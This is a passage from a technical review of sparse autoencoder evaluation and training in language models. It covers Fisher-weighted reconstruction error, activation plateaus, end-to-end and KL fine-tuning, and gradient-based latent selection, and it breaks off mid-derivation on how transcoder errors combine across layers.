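| Euclidean distance | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Fisher, matrix at the original message | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Fisher, matrix at the variant | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Fisher, path | 0.90 | 0.94 |

On Qwen3, the matrix at the original message was no better than Euclidean distance. Of the five variants it ranked as most disruptive, an average of 0.77 were actually in the top five, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. On GPT-2, the average was 1.39.

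Many of the mistakes involved function words such as pronouns and prepositions. In the stolen-card message, replacing "you" with "Vous" made Qwen3 reply in French, the largest change among the 50 variants. This variant ranked second by path length but 26th by the matrix at the original message.

These inputs were prompt embeddings, and a local approximation could be more or less accurate for SAE errors. An error in a middle layer passes through fewer layers than a change to the prompt, which should make the approximation more accurate. But it could be less accurate because an SAE reconstruction is usually a vector the network would never produce itself, whereas both ends of each pair were real prompts.

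The test also put Euclidean distance at an unusual disadvantage, because the pairs within a family were all about equally far apart. The standard deviation of their distances was only 15% of the mean on Qwen3 and 19% on GPT-2. SAE errors can vary much more in length, which would make squared error more predictive. But the test is a reasonable proxy for comparing SAEs with nearly the same squared error, which is when a better measure would help most.

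The changes in output were also realistic in size. The median symmetric divergence was 0.20 nats on Qwen3 and 0.15 on GPT-2, compared with 0.19 to 0.40 nats for the SAEs that Ognev and colleagues tested on four other models.

### Why a local metric fails for large errors

The formula $\tfrac12 e^\top G e$ keeps the second-order term of the KL divergence and drops everything from the third order up. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, give an explicit bound on what it leaves out. Let $D$ be the true KL divergence averaged over a set of activations, and $Q$ the average of $\tfrac12 e^\top G e$. Then

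$$|D - Q| \le \tfrac16\, \mathbb{E}\big[B\,\|e\|^3\big],$$

where $B$ is the largest third derivative of the divergence anywhere on the line from the original activation to the reconstruction. Doubling every error multiplies $Q$ by four but the cubed lengths in the bound by eight, so the guarantee weakens as errors grow. In the earlier two-token example, the third-order term is about a quarter of the second-order term for the error of 0.5 along coordinate 1, and slightly larger than it for the error of 2.

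The same bound shows when $Q$ can safely rank two SAEs. If their values of $Q$ differ by more than the sum of their two bounds, their true divergences must be in the same order. Otherwise, $Q$ could rank them in the wrong order.

Wang and colleagues turn this kind of bound into a validity radius, a length below which the formula is certain to be accurate. Suppose the terms left out are never larger than $C\|e\|^3$, and let $m$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ among the directions in use. The second-order term is then at least $\tfrac12 m\|e\|^2$. The terms left out are therefore at most a fraction $\eta$ of it whenever

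$$\|e\| \le \frac{\eta\, m}{2C}.$$

This is a worst-case guarantee, because it combines the least sensitive direction with the sharpest curvature. In GPT-2 Small, the largest eigenvalue of $G$ is tens of millions of times the smallest, so the same argument gives a radius tens of millions of times larger for an error along the most sensitive direction. The formula may still be accurate for errors outside the radius, but this isn't guaranteed.

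Wang and colleagues then tested steps far outside the validity radius, using a synthetic softmax model small enough for exact calculation. In each of 900 cases, they looked for the step that changes a chosen concept by a set amount with the least KL divergence. The median steps for the three model sizes were 82, 288 and 1,183 times the validity radius. The direction computed from $G$ was still almost identical to the exact best direction, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.997 in each size. Steps computed without $G$ caused 1.6 to 2.4 times as much divergence.

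This result is good news for steering, but scoring SAEs is a different problem. Choosing a direction requires only the relative costs of different directions. If the formula underestimates all of them by a factor of ten, the cheapest direction is still the cheapest. Small mistakes are also forgiving, since Wang and colleagues prove that, under the second-order formula, the extra cost of a wrong step $\tilde\delta$ compared with the best step $\delta^\star$ is

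$$\tfrac12(\tilde\delta - \delta^\star)^\top G\,(\tilde\delta - \delta^\star).$$

A mistake in an insensitive direction therefore costs almost nothing.

When researchers score an SAE, the error is already fixed, and the formula has to predict the size of its effect accurately. The score is an average over many activations. If the formula is accurate at most tokens but ten times too low at a few, the average can be badly wrong, and the ranking of two SAEs can change if one has more such tokens. The synthetic study compared directions and didn't report how close the predicted divergences were to the true ones.

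### Plateaus in activation space

In many language models, sensitivity changes abruptly from one activation to the next, so the omitted terms matter more than they would if it changed slowly.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 Small in random directions while keeping their length fixed. They drew these directions from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, then rose. They call the flat region an activation plateau. When they started from artificial activations drawn from the same distribution, the divergence rose immediately.

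One explanation is that networks suppress small amounts of noise, which they would need to do if many concepts share the same neurons. Heimersheim and Mendel also mention that GPT-2 may just behave strangely on activations unlike those it normally produces.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models. They took pairs of prompts, recorded the last token's activation after the first layer, and moved in a straight line from one activation to the other while measuring the change in the final activation. For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in", the final activation hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then hardly changed again. For similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of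 mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a fairly steady rate.

They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, and untrained networks didn't have them. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, but not in Gemma. This exception matters because many of the public SAEs that researchers study are for Gemma models.

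*Activation plateaus* (2025) traces the effect to the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large. Holding the attention outputs constant along the line made little difference, but holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus completely. The MLP Jacobians were small on the plateaus and large at the boundary between them. The boundary was sharper when the activation had more layers left to pass through, because the effects of successive layers multiply.

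The matrix $G = J^\top H J$ contains those Jacobians. At an activation in the middle of a plateau, $G$ is small and correctly predicts that small errors do little damage. But it contains no information about where the plateau ends, so the formula can greatly underestimate the damage from an error that crosses the boundary. Near a boundary, the formula can overestimate the damage, because $G$ is large there and the predicted divergence keeps growing with the square of the error, even though the real output stops changing once the activation has reached the next plateau.

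The results on prompts fit this picture. Cavanagh and colleagues measured the Fisher length of the same small step at several points between two prompts. Near the middle, the median length was 1.6 times the average at the two ends on Qwen3 and 4.2 times on GPT-2. Based on the medians at all the points, the path was about 1.3 times as long as an estimate from the two ends alone on Qwen3, and 2.4 times as long on GPT-2. Divergence grows with the square of distance, so using only the matrices at the two ends could underestimate a typical divergence by a factor of up to about 1.8 on Qwen3 and 6 on GPT-2.

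### Do SAE errors cross the boundaries?

A rotation of 40° moves an activation by 68% of its length. The Gemma SAE described at the start had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 between activations and reconstructions, or about 23°. If SAE errors behaved like random directions near the start of GPT-2, most would stay within the plateau. But an SAE is trained to preserve the content of an activation, so moving to the reconstruction may be more like moving between the activations of two similar prompts, which caused no sudden jump in the output.

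However, SAE errors aren't random, and in Gurnee's test they did more damage than isotropic errors of the same length. But isotropic errors are a weak comparison, because Heimersheim and Mendel, like Lee and Heimersheim, found them less harmful than errors with a realistic covariance. Heimersheim later became less confident in Heimersheim and Mendel's other main result, that moving towards another real activation leaves the plateau sooner than moving in a random direction, because differences in the baseline may explain much of it.

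The clearest sign of a plateau in SAE errors is the delayed, steep rise in damage that Lee and Heimersheim found for SAEs trained end-to-end. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* reports that activations assembled from SAE latents, unlike real activations, aren't surrounded by plateaus. A reconstruction is also a sum of latents, so it may lack a plateau too, in which case the matrix at $\hat{x}$ could be very different from the matrix at $x$.

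Some SAE errors probably cross boundaries. On those tokens, the reconstruction does the most harm and $G$ at the original activation is least informative. The formula should work best in late layers, where few layers remain to sharpen the boundaries. It should also work better for more accurate SAEs, because their errors are shorter. It could work less well for larger models, since their boundaries were sharper.

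### Tests on reconstruction errors

No published study appears to have compared $\tfrac12 e^\top G e$ with the measured KL divergence on SAE errors. Zaher and colleagues call the metric a natural one and run experiments on 844 public SAEs, but they don't compute it.

The unfinished test of sensitivity-weighted distortion (SWD) by mongoobi would fill part of this gap if completed. The plan was to train SAEs on two Pythia models at several sparsity levels and check whether $1/\mathrm{SWD}$ tracked the loss after substitution better than explained variance, cosine similarity and normalised squared error did.

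The post gives weak evidence of a difference. With 100 million training tokens, the larger model's SAE had an explained variance 0.096 higher than the smaller model's, but its loss score was only 0.009 higher. The two scores have different scales, so the tenfold ratio between these gaps has no clear meaning. mongoobi acknowledges that the way explained variance is normalised might account for the discrepancy.

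The planned test also has the wrong target. SWD squares the change in loss, so it penalises a decrease in loss as much as an equal increase. *ScopeSAE* reports that substituting its own SAE lowers the model's cross-entropy, even though at 64 active latents its KL divergence is more than four times that of a TopK SAE (495 against 109, on the paper's scale). The paper attributes this to the SAE shifting probability towards the correct next token, which counts as a departure from the original model. A test of a Fisher-weighted distance should therefore use KL divergence as the outcome.

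The nearest thing to a direct test is the work by Bernas and colleagues, who used older methods of splitting activations into components, such as singular value decomposition, instead of SAEs. Across seven language models, they chose how much of each component to keep according to different goals, substituted the result, and measured both squared error and KL divergence:

| What the selection tries to preserve | Share of components kept | Unexplained variance | KL divergence, as a share of cross-entropy |
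|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.009 |
| The prediction | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.020 |
| Activations of the fully trained model, rebuilt from an earlier checkpoint | 28.6% | 1.006 | 0.093 |

The selections that aimed to preserve the prediction explained only about 4% of the variance in the activations, but changed the predictions very little. The selections in the last row had nearly the same squared error but changed the predictions more than four times as much. The comparison is rough, because the figures are medians over many layers and checkpoints and the last row involves a harder task, but it shows that errors of about the same size can have very different effects.

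Bernas and colleagues explain such differences with an exact identity, $Q = \tfrac12 \bar\lambda R$, where $R$ is the average squared error and $\bar\lambda$ is the average sensitivity in the directions of the errors. If $Q$ were a good approximation to the KL divergence, dividing the last column of the table by the one before it would give the relative sensitivities. The output would then be about half as sensitive, per unit of squared error, to the errors in the second row as to those in the first. But Bernas and colleagues didn't measure $\bar\lambda$ or compute $Q$, so the results don't show whether the formula predicts the KL divergence accurately. The gradients they recorded give only a version of the empirical Fisher.

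*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) adds evidence that squared error is a poor guide for individual prompts. It examines six SAEs at one location in Gemma-3 1B and tests how well the separate effects of their features explain the model's behaviour when several features act together. Unexplained variance was almost unrelated to how often the explanation got the sign of the effect wrong, with rank correlations between −0.11 and −0.01 on three tasks. A measure based on the features' effects on behaviour reached correlations of 0.27 to 0.43, but it had an advantage because it uses the same kind of information as the outcome. The study didn't include a Fisher-weighted distance.

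### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers would take around 30 SAEs of different designs, sizes and sparsity levels for the same layer of one model. For 50,000 tokens, they would replace one activation at a time with each SAE's reconstruction and measure the KL divergence. They would also calculate squared error, the Fisher-weighted distance at the original activation, and versions that need less compute, such as SWD with sampled tokens or a single matrix averaged over text. This would require 1.5 million Jacobian products, about as many as Cavanagh and colleagues computed in five GPU-hours for Qwen3-0.6B, though longer texts would take more time.

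The most important test would be whether each distance ranks the SAEs correctly by average KL divergence, especially where squared error fails, as it does for TopK and RouteSAE. A second test would rank the 30 errors at each activation separately. High correlations across different tokens would be less convincing, because the Fisher-weighted distance depends heavily on how certain the model is. A simpler score, such as squared error multiplied by a measure of the model's uncertainty, might do as well, so the experiment should include one.

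Shrinking the errors would show why the formula fails, if it does. Researchers could multiply each error by a factor $t$ between 0.01 and 1 and plot

$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t)}{\tfrac12 t^2\, e^\top G e}.$$

For errors with a nonzero Fisher length, this ratio must approach 1 as $t$ approaches zero, so any other result would point to a coding mistake or rounding error. If the ratio stays near 1 up to full size, the local formula is good enough. A sudden rise at, say, $t = 0.6$ would suggest that the error has crossed the edge of a plateau. Repeating the measurement with covariance-matched noise of the same length could show whether the formula fails only for SAE errors or for any realistic error of that size.

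The experiment should test early and late layers, and should include both GPT-2, which has plateaus, and Gemma, which apparently doesn't. One version should replace the activations at every position, as ordinary substitution tests do, because errors at different positions can reinforce or cancel each other. If the distance works only for single errors in late layers, it could still help researchers compare individual latents there, but it couldn't replace the substitution test as a score for whole SAEs.

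## Does training on the output make sparse dictionaries more faithful?

Researchers can use the substitution test to train an SAE as well as to score one. The output KL divergence depends smoothly on the reconstruction, so they can backpropagate it through the later layers and adjust the SAE to lower it, while keeping the language model's weights fixed. This training doesn't rely on the local formula $\tfrac12 e^\top G e$, because it measures the whole error's actual effect on the output at every step.

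Early results on ordinary SAEs gave a reason to train them on the output. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) examined SAEs on models of formal languages, which follow strict rules, and found that most features had no causal effect on the models' computation.

### End-to-end training

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared three losses. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the original activation at layer $k$, and $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ the activation there after the SAE's reconstruction has replaced the original at layer $l$. With $z$ for the latents and $L$ for the number of layers, the losses are

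$$\begin{aligned}
\text{local:}\quad & \|x^{(l)} - \hat{x}^{(l)}\|_2^2 + \phi\|z\|_1 \\
\text{end-to-end:}\quad & D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \phi\|z\|_1 \\
\text{end-to-end with later layers:}\quad & D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \phi\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|x^{(k)} - \hat{x}^{(k)}\|_2^2
\end{aligned}$$

The local loss is the one used in ordinary SAE training. The end-to-end loss doesn't compare activations, so the reconstruction can be any vector that leads to the right prediction. The last loss adds squared error at every later layer, but not at the SAE's own layer.

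The main experiments used GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 46,080 latents and about 410 million tokens of web text. The table compares SAEs that raise cross-entropy by about the same amount. The last column gives the average length of the reconstruction relative to the original activation, excluding each text's first token.

| Layer | Training loss | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in cross-entropy (nats) | Relative length |
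|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 | 0.98 |
| | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 | 0.67 |
| | With later layers | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 | 0.74 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 | 0.92 |
| | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 | 0.31 |
| | With later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 | 0.56 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 | 0.91 |
| | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 | 0.15 |
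| | With later layers | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 | 0.32 |

The ordinary SAEs needed 2.2 to 2.6 times as many active latents as the end-to-end ones for about the same increase in cross-entropy. At roughly equal sparsity in layer 6 (37 to 43 active latents), cross-entropy rose by 0.228 nats with the ordinary SAE, 0.099 with the end-to-end one and 0.124 with later-layer matching. Training the ordinary SAE on twice as much text or giving it a larger dictionary hardly helped. Braun and colleagues found a similar advantage for end-to-end training on TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter model trained on short, simple stories.

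Training on the output made squared error much worse. A reconstruction with 31% of the original length must miss the original by at least 69% of that length, so the normalised squared error of the end-to-end SAE at layer 6 averages at least 0.48. This SAE still degraded the model's output no more than the ordinary SAE did, and it used fewer than half as many active latents, although its squared error alone would make it look useless.

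Layer normalisation explains part of the discrepancy, since each block rescales its input and largely undoes the shrinkage. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the explained variance of the end-to-end SAEs improved greatly. These SAEs still explained less variance than the ordinary SAE, because their reconstructions also pointed in less accurate directions.

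Training with later-layer matching lets the SAE leave out variation that barely affects the output. For example, the first principal component at layer 10 is almost exactly the direction of the massive activations at each text's first token. The SAE reproduced this component well at the first token (a correlation of 0.996 with the original) but poorly elsewhere (0.26). To test whether this mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced the component at every position after the first with values from different texts. The resulting output KL divergence was only 0.01 nats, less than for any of the other first 30 principal components.

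The ordinary SAE reconstructed this component faithfully everywhere. It also had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from that direction, in a region where the other SAE had two. This is an example of the mismatch between variance and sensitivity in a real network. Training on squared error led the SAE to devote capacity to a high-variance component that the later layers barely use.

End-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long as training an ordinary SAE. At layer 6, it took 11 hours and 20 minutes on one NVIDIA A100, compared with 4 hours and 45 minutes.

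### A short fine-tune at the end

Most of the benefit turned out not to require end-to-end training from the start. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Adam Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens and then switched to a mixed loss for the last 25 million:

$$\tfrac12\Big(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{current squared error}}{\text{current KL divergence}}$$

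The factor $\alpha$ changes with every batch but is held constant when computing the gradient. It keeps the two terms equal in value, so any sparsity penalty keeps the weight it had before the switch. Squared error was 50 to 1,000 times the KL divergence, so without $\alpha$ the balance between the two terms would depend on the model and layer.

Fine-tuning reduced the increase in cross-entropy caused by the SAE by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token. Fine-tuning did worse with 20 active latents, where it had not yet converged. With 160, even training on squared error alone did about as well as full end-to-end training.

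The reduction is smaller than in the original work, where end-to-end training cut the loss increase by more than 55% at equal sparsity. The design of the SAEs may explain some of the difference. Braun and colleagues penalised the size of the latents, and an end-to-end SAE can lower that penalty by producing reconstructions with small norms, which layer normalisation then rescales. Karvonen's Gemma comparison used TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

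Applying the output-based loss to only a few tokens saves compute. By Karvonen's count, this loss takes four times as much language-model compute per token as ordinary training, because it needs two forward passes and a backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Using it for the last 5% of tokens therefore adds around 15% to the language-model compute. The increase is larger for projects that ordinarily stop the model at a middle layer or reuse stored activations for several SAEs. For six SAEs at the middle layer, full end-to-end training could take 48 times as much compute for the activations as ordinary training that does both.

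Karvonen also tried adding a small trainable layer after the SAE, which gave about 60% of the benefit of fine-tuning. Restricting the change in the SAE's weights to a rank-2 matrix gave more than half of it. Combining methods brought little further improvement, so the methods probably correct the same error.

A low-rank correction makes sense if the prediction is sensitive to only a few directions, as the low effective ranks of $G$ suggest. But those directions would also have to be similar across contexts, which Karvonen's experiments don't test.

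Google researchers have since adopted the method. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe fine-tuning "a select few" of their SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models with the loss

$$\frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{1 + \beta},$$

which equals Karvonen's when $\beta = 1$. Their evaluation doesn't compare the fine-tuned dictionaries with the versions trained only on squared error, so the release shows that the method is practical at scale but not how much it helps.

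Training on the output can use the actual text as its target instead of the model's own output. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), for example, replaces squared error with cross-entropy on the text of a reasoning step. An SAE can lower this loss by helping to predict the text better than the original model would, so a low loss isn't evidence that the SAE preserves the model's output.

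### Did the features improve?

Lower KL divergence is a weak reason to prefer a dictionary if its features are harder to use. Braun and colleagues had one language model describe features and another predict from the descriptions when they would activate. At similar sparsity, features learned with later-layer matching scored the same as ordinary ones. When the dictionaries did similar damage to the original model's output predictions, the features learned with later-layer matching scored higher at layers 2 and 6, with no significant difference at layer 10.

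Those tests left out the plain end-to-end SAE. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reports a later blind test in which three human raters judged plain end-to-end features slightly less interpretable than ordinary TopK features.

Karvonen's fine-tuned SAEs had mixed results on SAEBench. ReLU SAEs scored higher on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a concept, and on RAVEL, which tests whether changing one fact about something (such as the country a city is in) leaves related facts unchanged. They scored lower on spurious correlation removal (SCR), which tests whether removing selected latents makes a biased classifier less biased. The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent, with higher scores on SCR and lower scores on RAVEL.

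SAEs trained end-to-end throughout had similar cross-entropy to the fine-tuned ones but scored notably worse on RAVEL, SCR, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and absorption. TPP tests whether removing latents for one concept leaves related concepts intact, and absorption occurs when a specific latent activates in place of a more general one that should cover the same cases.

Two of these four results are now weak evidence. Chanin's audit of SAEBench found that SCR and TPP scores could fall as an SAE trained for longer, which would mean that an untrained SAE was better than a trained one. Both scores were also noisy. With 50 latents removed, the average TPP score was 0.094, and two SAEs each tested once would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

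RAVEL's disentanglement score was much steadier. Differences as small as 0.004 were reliable, so the drop on RAVEL is harder to dismiss as noise. Chanin did not audit absorption.

The audit also helps explain the mixed results for fine-tuning. The metrics tended to agree when ranking SAEs with very different designs (average rank correlation 0.44), but hardly agreed when ranking SAEs that differed in only one setting (0.08). A fine-tuned SAE is very similar to the original, so small gains and losses could be mostly noise. Karvonen's comparison does not include the most reliable metric in the audit, a larger version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, which was added to SAEBench after the benchmark was published.

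Karvonen suggests that full end-to-end training may perform worse because it can't shuffle activations from different texts, so each batch contains many neighbouring tokens. But larger batches, which should reduce this problem, made almost no difference when Karvonen tried them in fine-tuning. End-to-end SAEs may instead represent the model's computation more faithfully, while the benchmarks favour features that are easier for people to interpret. It is also possible that these SAEs reproduce the model's output through a different computation from the model's own.

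### Right output, different route

An end-to-end SAE can change what the later layers do. Suppose a middle layer can make "Paris" the most likely next token in two ways, either through a representation of France or through a transformation that the network normally uses for something else. If the second way needs fewer latents, end-to-end training will favour it. The SAE's features would then describe a route to the answer that the original network doesn't take, even though the KL divergence is low.

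Braun and colleagues raised this objection themselves, and their results support it. Inserting the plain end-to-end SAE moved the activations at every later layer much further from the originals than inserting an ordinary SAE that worsened the predictions by a similar amount. The end-to-end SAE also learned quite different features when trained with a different random seed, whereas ordinary SAEs learned similar features each time.

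The pullback metric $G$ may explain the differences between seeds. $G$ is close to zero in most directions, so many reconstructions lead to nearly the same prediction, and the KL loss does not favor the one closest to the original activation. The random initialization can then determine which features the SAE learns.

However, unstable features don't prove a different route. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of SAE features were stable across seeds with 64 active latents, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Stability can therefore fall sharply just because more latents are active. That doesn't explain the contrast in Braun's experiments, where the unstable end-to-end SAE had the fewest active latents, but it makes stability by itself a poor test of faithfulness.

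Other evidence suggests that end-to-end reconstructions are unusual inputs for the later layers. A vector with 15% to 67% of the normal length is unlike anything the network ordinarily produces. Lee and Heimersheim found that the features of end-to-end SAEs affect the output no more strongly than ordinary features do, though their effects should be unusually strong if these SAEs had found the directions that matter most to the network. Olmo and colleagues credit Lee and Heimersheim with the hypothesis that end-to-end SAEs lower their loss by using regions outside the normal range of activations.

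The term for later layers is meant to answer this objection. If a reconstruction reproduced the next layer's activations exactly at every position, all later computation would be identical to the original model's, because each layer computes only from its input. In practice, adding the term reduced the squared error at later layers almost to the level of an ordinary SAE. The features also became similar across seeds, and the output-trained SAE kept most of its advantage in sparsity.

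This is good evidence that the new SAE doesn't drastically change the computation in later layers, but it doesn't show that the computation is the same. An ordinary SAE also causes errors at later layers, so matching its score only shows that the new SAE stays about as close to the original computation as the ordinary one does. The score is also a squared error, which has the same weakness at later layers as at the SAE's own layer.

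Requiring an SAE to match later activations also sacrifices some of the intended benefit of end-to-end training. A component that no layer uses stays in the residual stream, so the SAE must devote some capacity to reconstructing it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term may encourage less important features. The size of any such effect depends on $\beta$, which they set to 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10.

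Karvonen's loss keeps the reconstruction close to the original in a simpler way, with squared error at the SAE's own layer. Adding this term to KL divergence greatly reduced squared error and barely changed cross-entropy. However, the SAEs that did notably worse on RAVEL and absorption were also trained with this mixed loss, from the start of training. Adding squared error therefore doesn't guarantee features as useful as those from ordinary training. No comparable benchmark results exist for later-layer matching, so Karvonen's experiments don't replicate the part of Braun's work that addresses the objection.

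Researchers could run a stronger test by removing the same feature contribution from both the original activation and the reconstruction, then comparing the resulting changes at each later layer. If the SAE preserves how the network computes its output, the two sets of changes should agree. Braun and colleagues compared activations without intervening on them, and these can match even when the network would respond differently to a change.

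Low output divergence doesn't show that training found meaningful features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values produced about the same KL divergence and cross-entropy as fully trained ones, but did worse by other measures. In one comparison, freezing a random decoder lowered explained variance, which is calculated from squared error, from 0.81 to between 0.27 and 0.43, and lowered the accuracy of a probe on a single latent from 0.77 to about 0.70.

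### Using gradients to choose latents

Olmo and colleagues looked for a way to use information about the output without putting it in the dictionary's training loss. They first added random errors to GPT-2's activations and found that an error's size was only weakly related to the resulting change in cross-entropy. Errors of the same size could differ in effect by a factor of 1,000. The gradient of the cross-entropy predicted the change better, especially for small errors in later layers.

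Their gradient SAE (g-SAE) is a TopK SAE with a different rule for choosing latents. Instead of the $k$ latents with the largest values $z_i$, it keeps the $k$ with the highest scores

$$s_i = z_i\big(1 + \beta\,|d_i^\top g|\big), \qquad g = \nabla_x \mathcal{L},$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction in the decoder and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's cross-entropy on the token that actually comes next. To first order, $z_i d_i^\top g$ is the change in that loss from adding the latent's contribution. With $\beta = 10^5$ and average values of $|d_i^\top g|$ between 2 and 3 hundred-thousandths, the gradient multiplies a typical score by 3 to 4, and by more for latents with a stronger effect on the loss.

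After the selection, the SAE adds up the chosen latents with their ordinary values $z_i$, and the training loss is still $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$. The gradient therefore affects training only through the choice of latents. Latents with strong effects get more chances to activate and be trained, but the loss penalizes an error in a sensitive direction no more than an error of the same length in any other direction.

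A g-SAE scores each latent separately, so it gives high scores even to two latents whose effects on the loss would cancel. Minimising $e^\top G e$ would instead weight the error that remains after all the latents are summed.

Another problem is that the choice of latents depends on the real next token, which the model is supposed to predict. The reconstruction can therefore carry information about that token that the original activation didn't contain, and this could account for some of the improvement in cross-entropy. Using a token sampled from the model's own prediction would avoid the problem, as it does in estimates of the Fisher matrix.

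At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, g-SAEs had about the same normalised error as TopK SAEs but raised the model's cross-entropy slightly less, mainly when more latents were active. With 32 active latents per token, 34% of g-SAE latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end SAEs. The advantage in cross-entropy held across several sizes of GPT-2.

The largest improvement was in steering. Olmo and colleagues added each latent's direction to the activations and measured the effect on the tokens it points towards in the unembedding matrix. On average, the g-SAE's latents raised the probability of those tokens more than five times as much as TopK latents did, while adding less probability to other tokens. The strongest latents in each SAE had about the same effect, but fewer of the g-SAE's latents had no effect. The human raters found the two SAEs' features about equally interpretable.

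This test favours latents that directly promote particular next tokens. A latent that affects the output through several later steps, such as one that tracks whether a sentence is a question, might score poorly. Using a g-SAE also requires a forward and a backward pass through the later layers for every activation, even after training, though Olmo and colleagues saw no significant increase in computational overhead on GPT-2.

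*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), an earlier attempt to use derivatives, changes the coordinates of the activations instead of training a sparse dictionary. It aligns the coordinates with the singular vectors of the Jacobian between neighbouring layers, orders them by their effect on the next layer, and drops those that don't affect the output. It aimed to find features that interact with only a few others. The method worked on a network that does modular addition and on a small image classifier. On TinyStories-1M and GPT-2 small, the features still interacted densely and were no easier to interpret than principal components.

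A likely reason is superposition, since a basis can't give separate directions to more concepts than the activation has numbers, however it weights them.

### Has anyone trained an SAE on the Fisher-weighted error?

None of these methods minimises $e^\top G e$. A loss that did could look like this:

$$e^\top G e + \mu\|e\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1, \qquad e = \hat{x} - x$$

In training, stored gradients of sampled tokens could provide a cheap estimate of the first term.

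The second term would be essential. With $\mu = 0$, the SAE could ignore every direction in which $G$ is zero, so it could reproduce the output through different computations in later layers, as can happen with plain end-to-end training. It could also drift so far from the original activation that the local formula no longer applied, a risk that end-to-end training avoids. A Fisher-weighted loss would therefore probably work best for fine-tuning an SAE whose errors are already fairly small.

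No published work appears to have trained an SAE on such a loss as of December 2026. Zaher and colleagues leave the idea to future work. Several methods sound similar but do something else:

- *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a Jacobian term to the loss, but uses it to make the connections between latents before and after an MLP sparse. The term doesn't weight reconstruction errors.
- *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses Fisher information from the sparse-coding model itself, not from the language model's predictions. It rescales the training updates so that rare features aren't neglected.
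- Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, rescales the updates to the decoder with a matrix that records how strongly latents activate together. In a test with artificial features planted in the activations of Pythia-410M, this raised the average cosine similarity between learned and planted directions from 0.17 to 0.48.

Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAEs do change the loss, but to keep information that a linear predictor can read rather than to preserve the model's output.

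Picozzi also provides the best sign that a Fisher-weighted loss could work. In each of 303 trials on Pythia-410M, Picozzi set one active SAE feature to zero and compared the predicted damage, $\tfrac12 e^\top G e$, with the measured KL divergence. The prediction had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured divergence, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength.

These errors come from removing a single latent, so they don't show how accurate the formula is for an SAE's full reconstruction error. But choosing which latents to keep is a large part of what an SAE does, and the metric at the original activation seems accurate enough for that decision. A useful next experiment would be to fine-tune copies of the same SAE with Karvonen's loss and with the Fisher-weighted loss, using equal compute, and compare their KL divergence, their errors at later layers and the effects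 of removing their features.

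## What changes when whole layers are replaced?

With an SAE at a single layer, the original network still computes everything that follows. A replacement model replaces many MLPs with transcoders, so every transcoder after the first receives an activation that earlier transcoders have changed. Small errors at each layer can add up to a large change in the output, or they can cancel out.

### How errors at two layers combine

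Consider a network with two MLPs, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and leave attention aside. Each MLP reads the residual stream and adds its output to it:

$$x_2 = x_1 + f_1(x_1), \qquad h = x_2 + f_2(x_2).$$

Two transcoders, $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$, take the place of the MLPs. On the original activations, their errors are $e_1 = \hat f_1(x_1) - f_1(x_1)$ and $e_2 = \hat f_2(x_2) - f_2(x_2)$. In the replacement model, however, the second transcoder receives $x_2 + e_1$ instead of $x_2$. If $\hat F_2$ is its Jacobian, the final activation moves by

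$$\Delta \approx (I + \hat F_2)\,e_1 + e_2.$$

The first error therefore reaches the end by two routes, along the residual stream and through the second transcoder's response to it. With $a = (I + \hat F_2)\,e_1$, the predicted output KL divergence is

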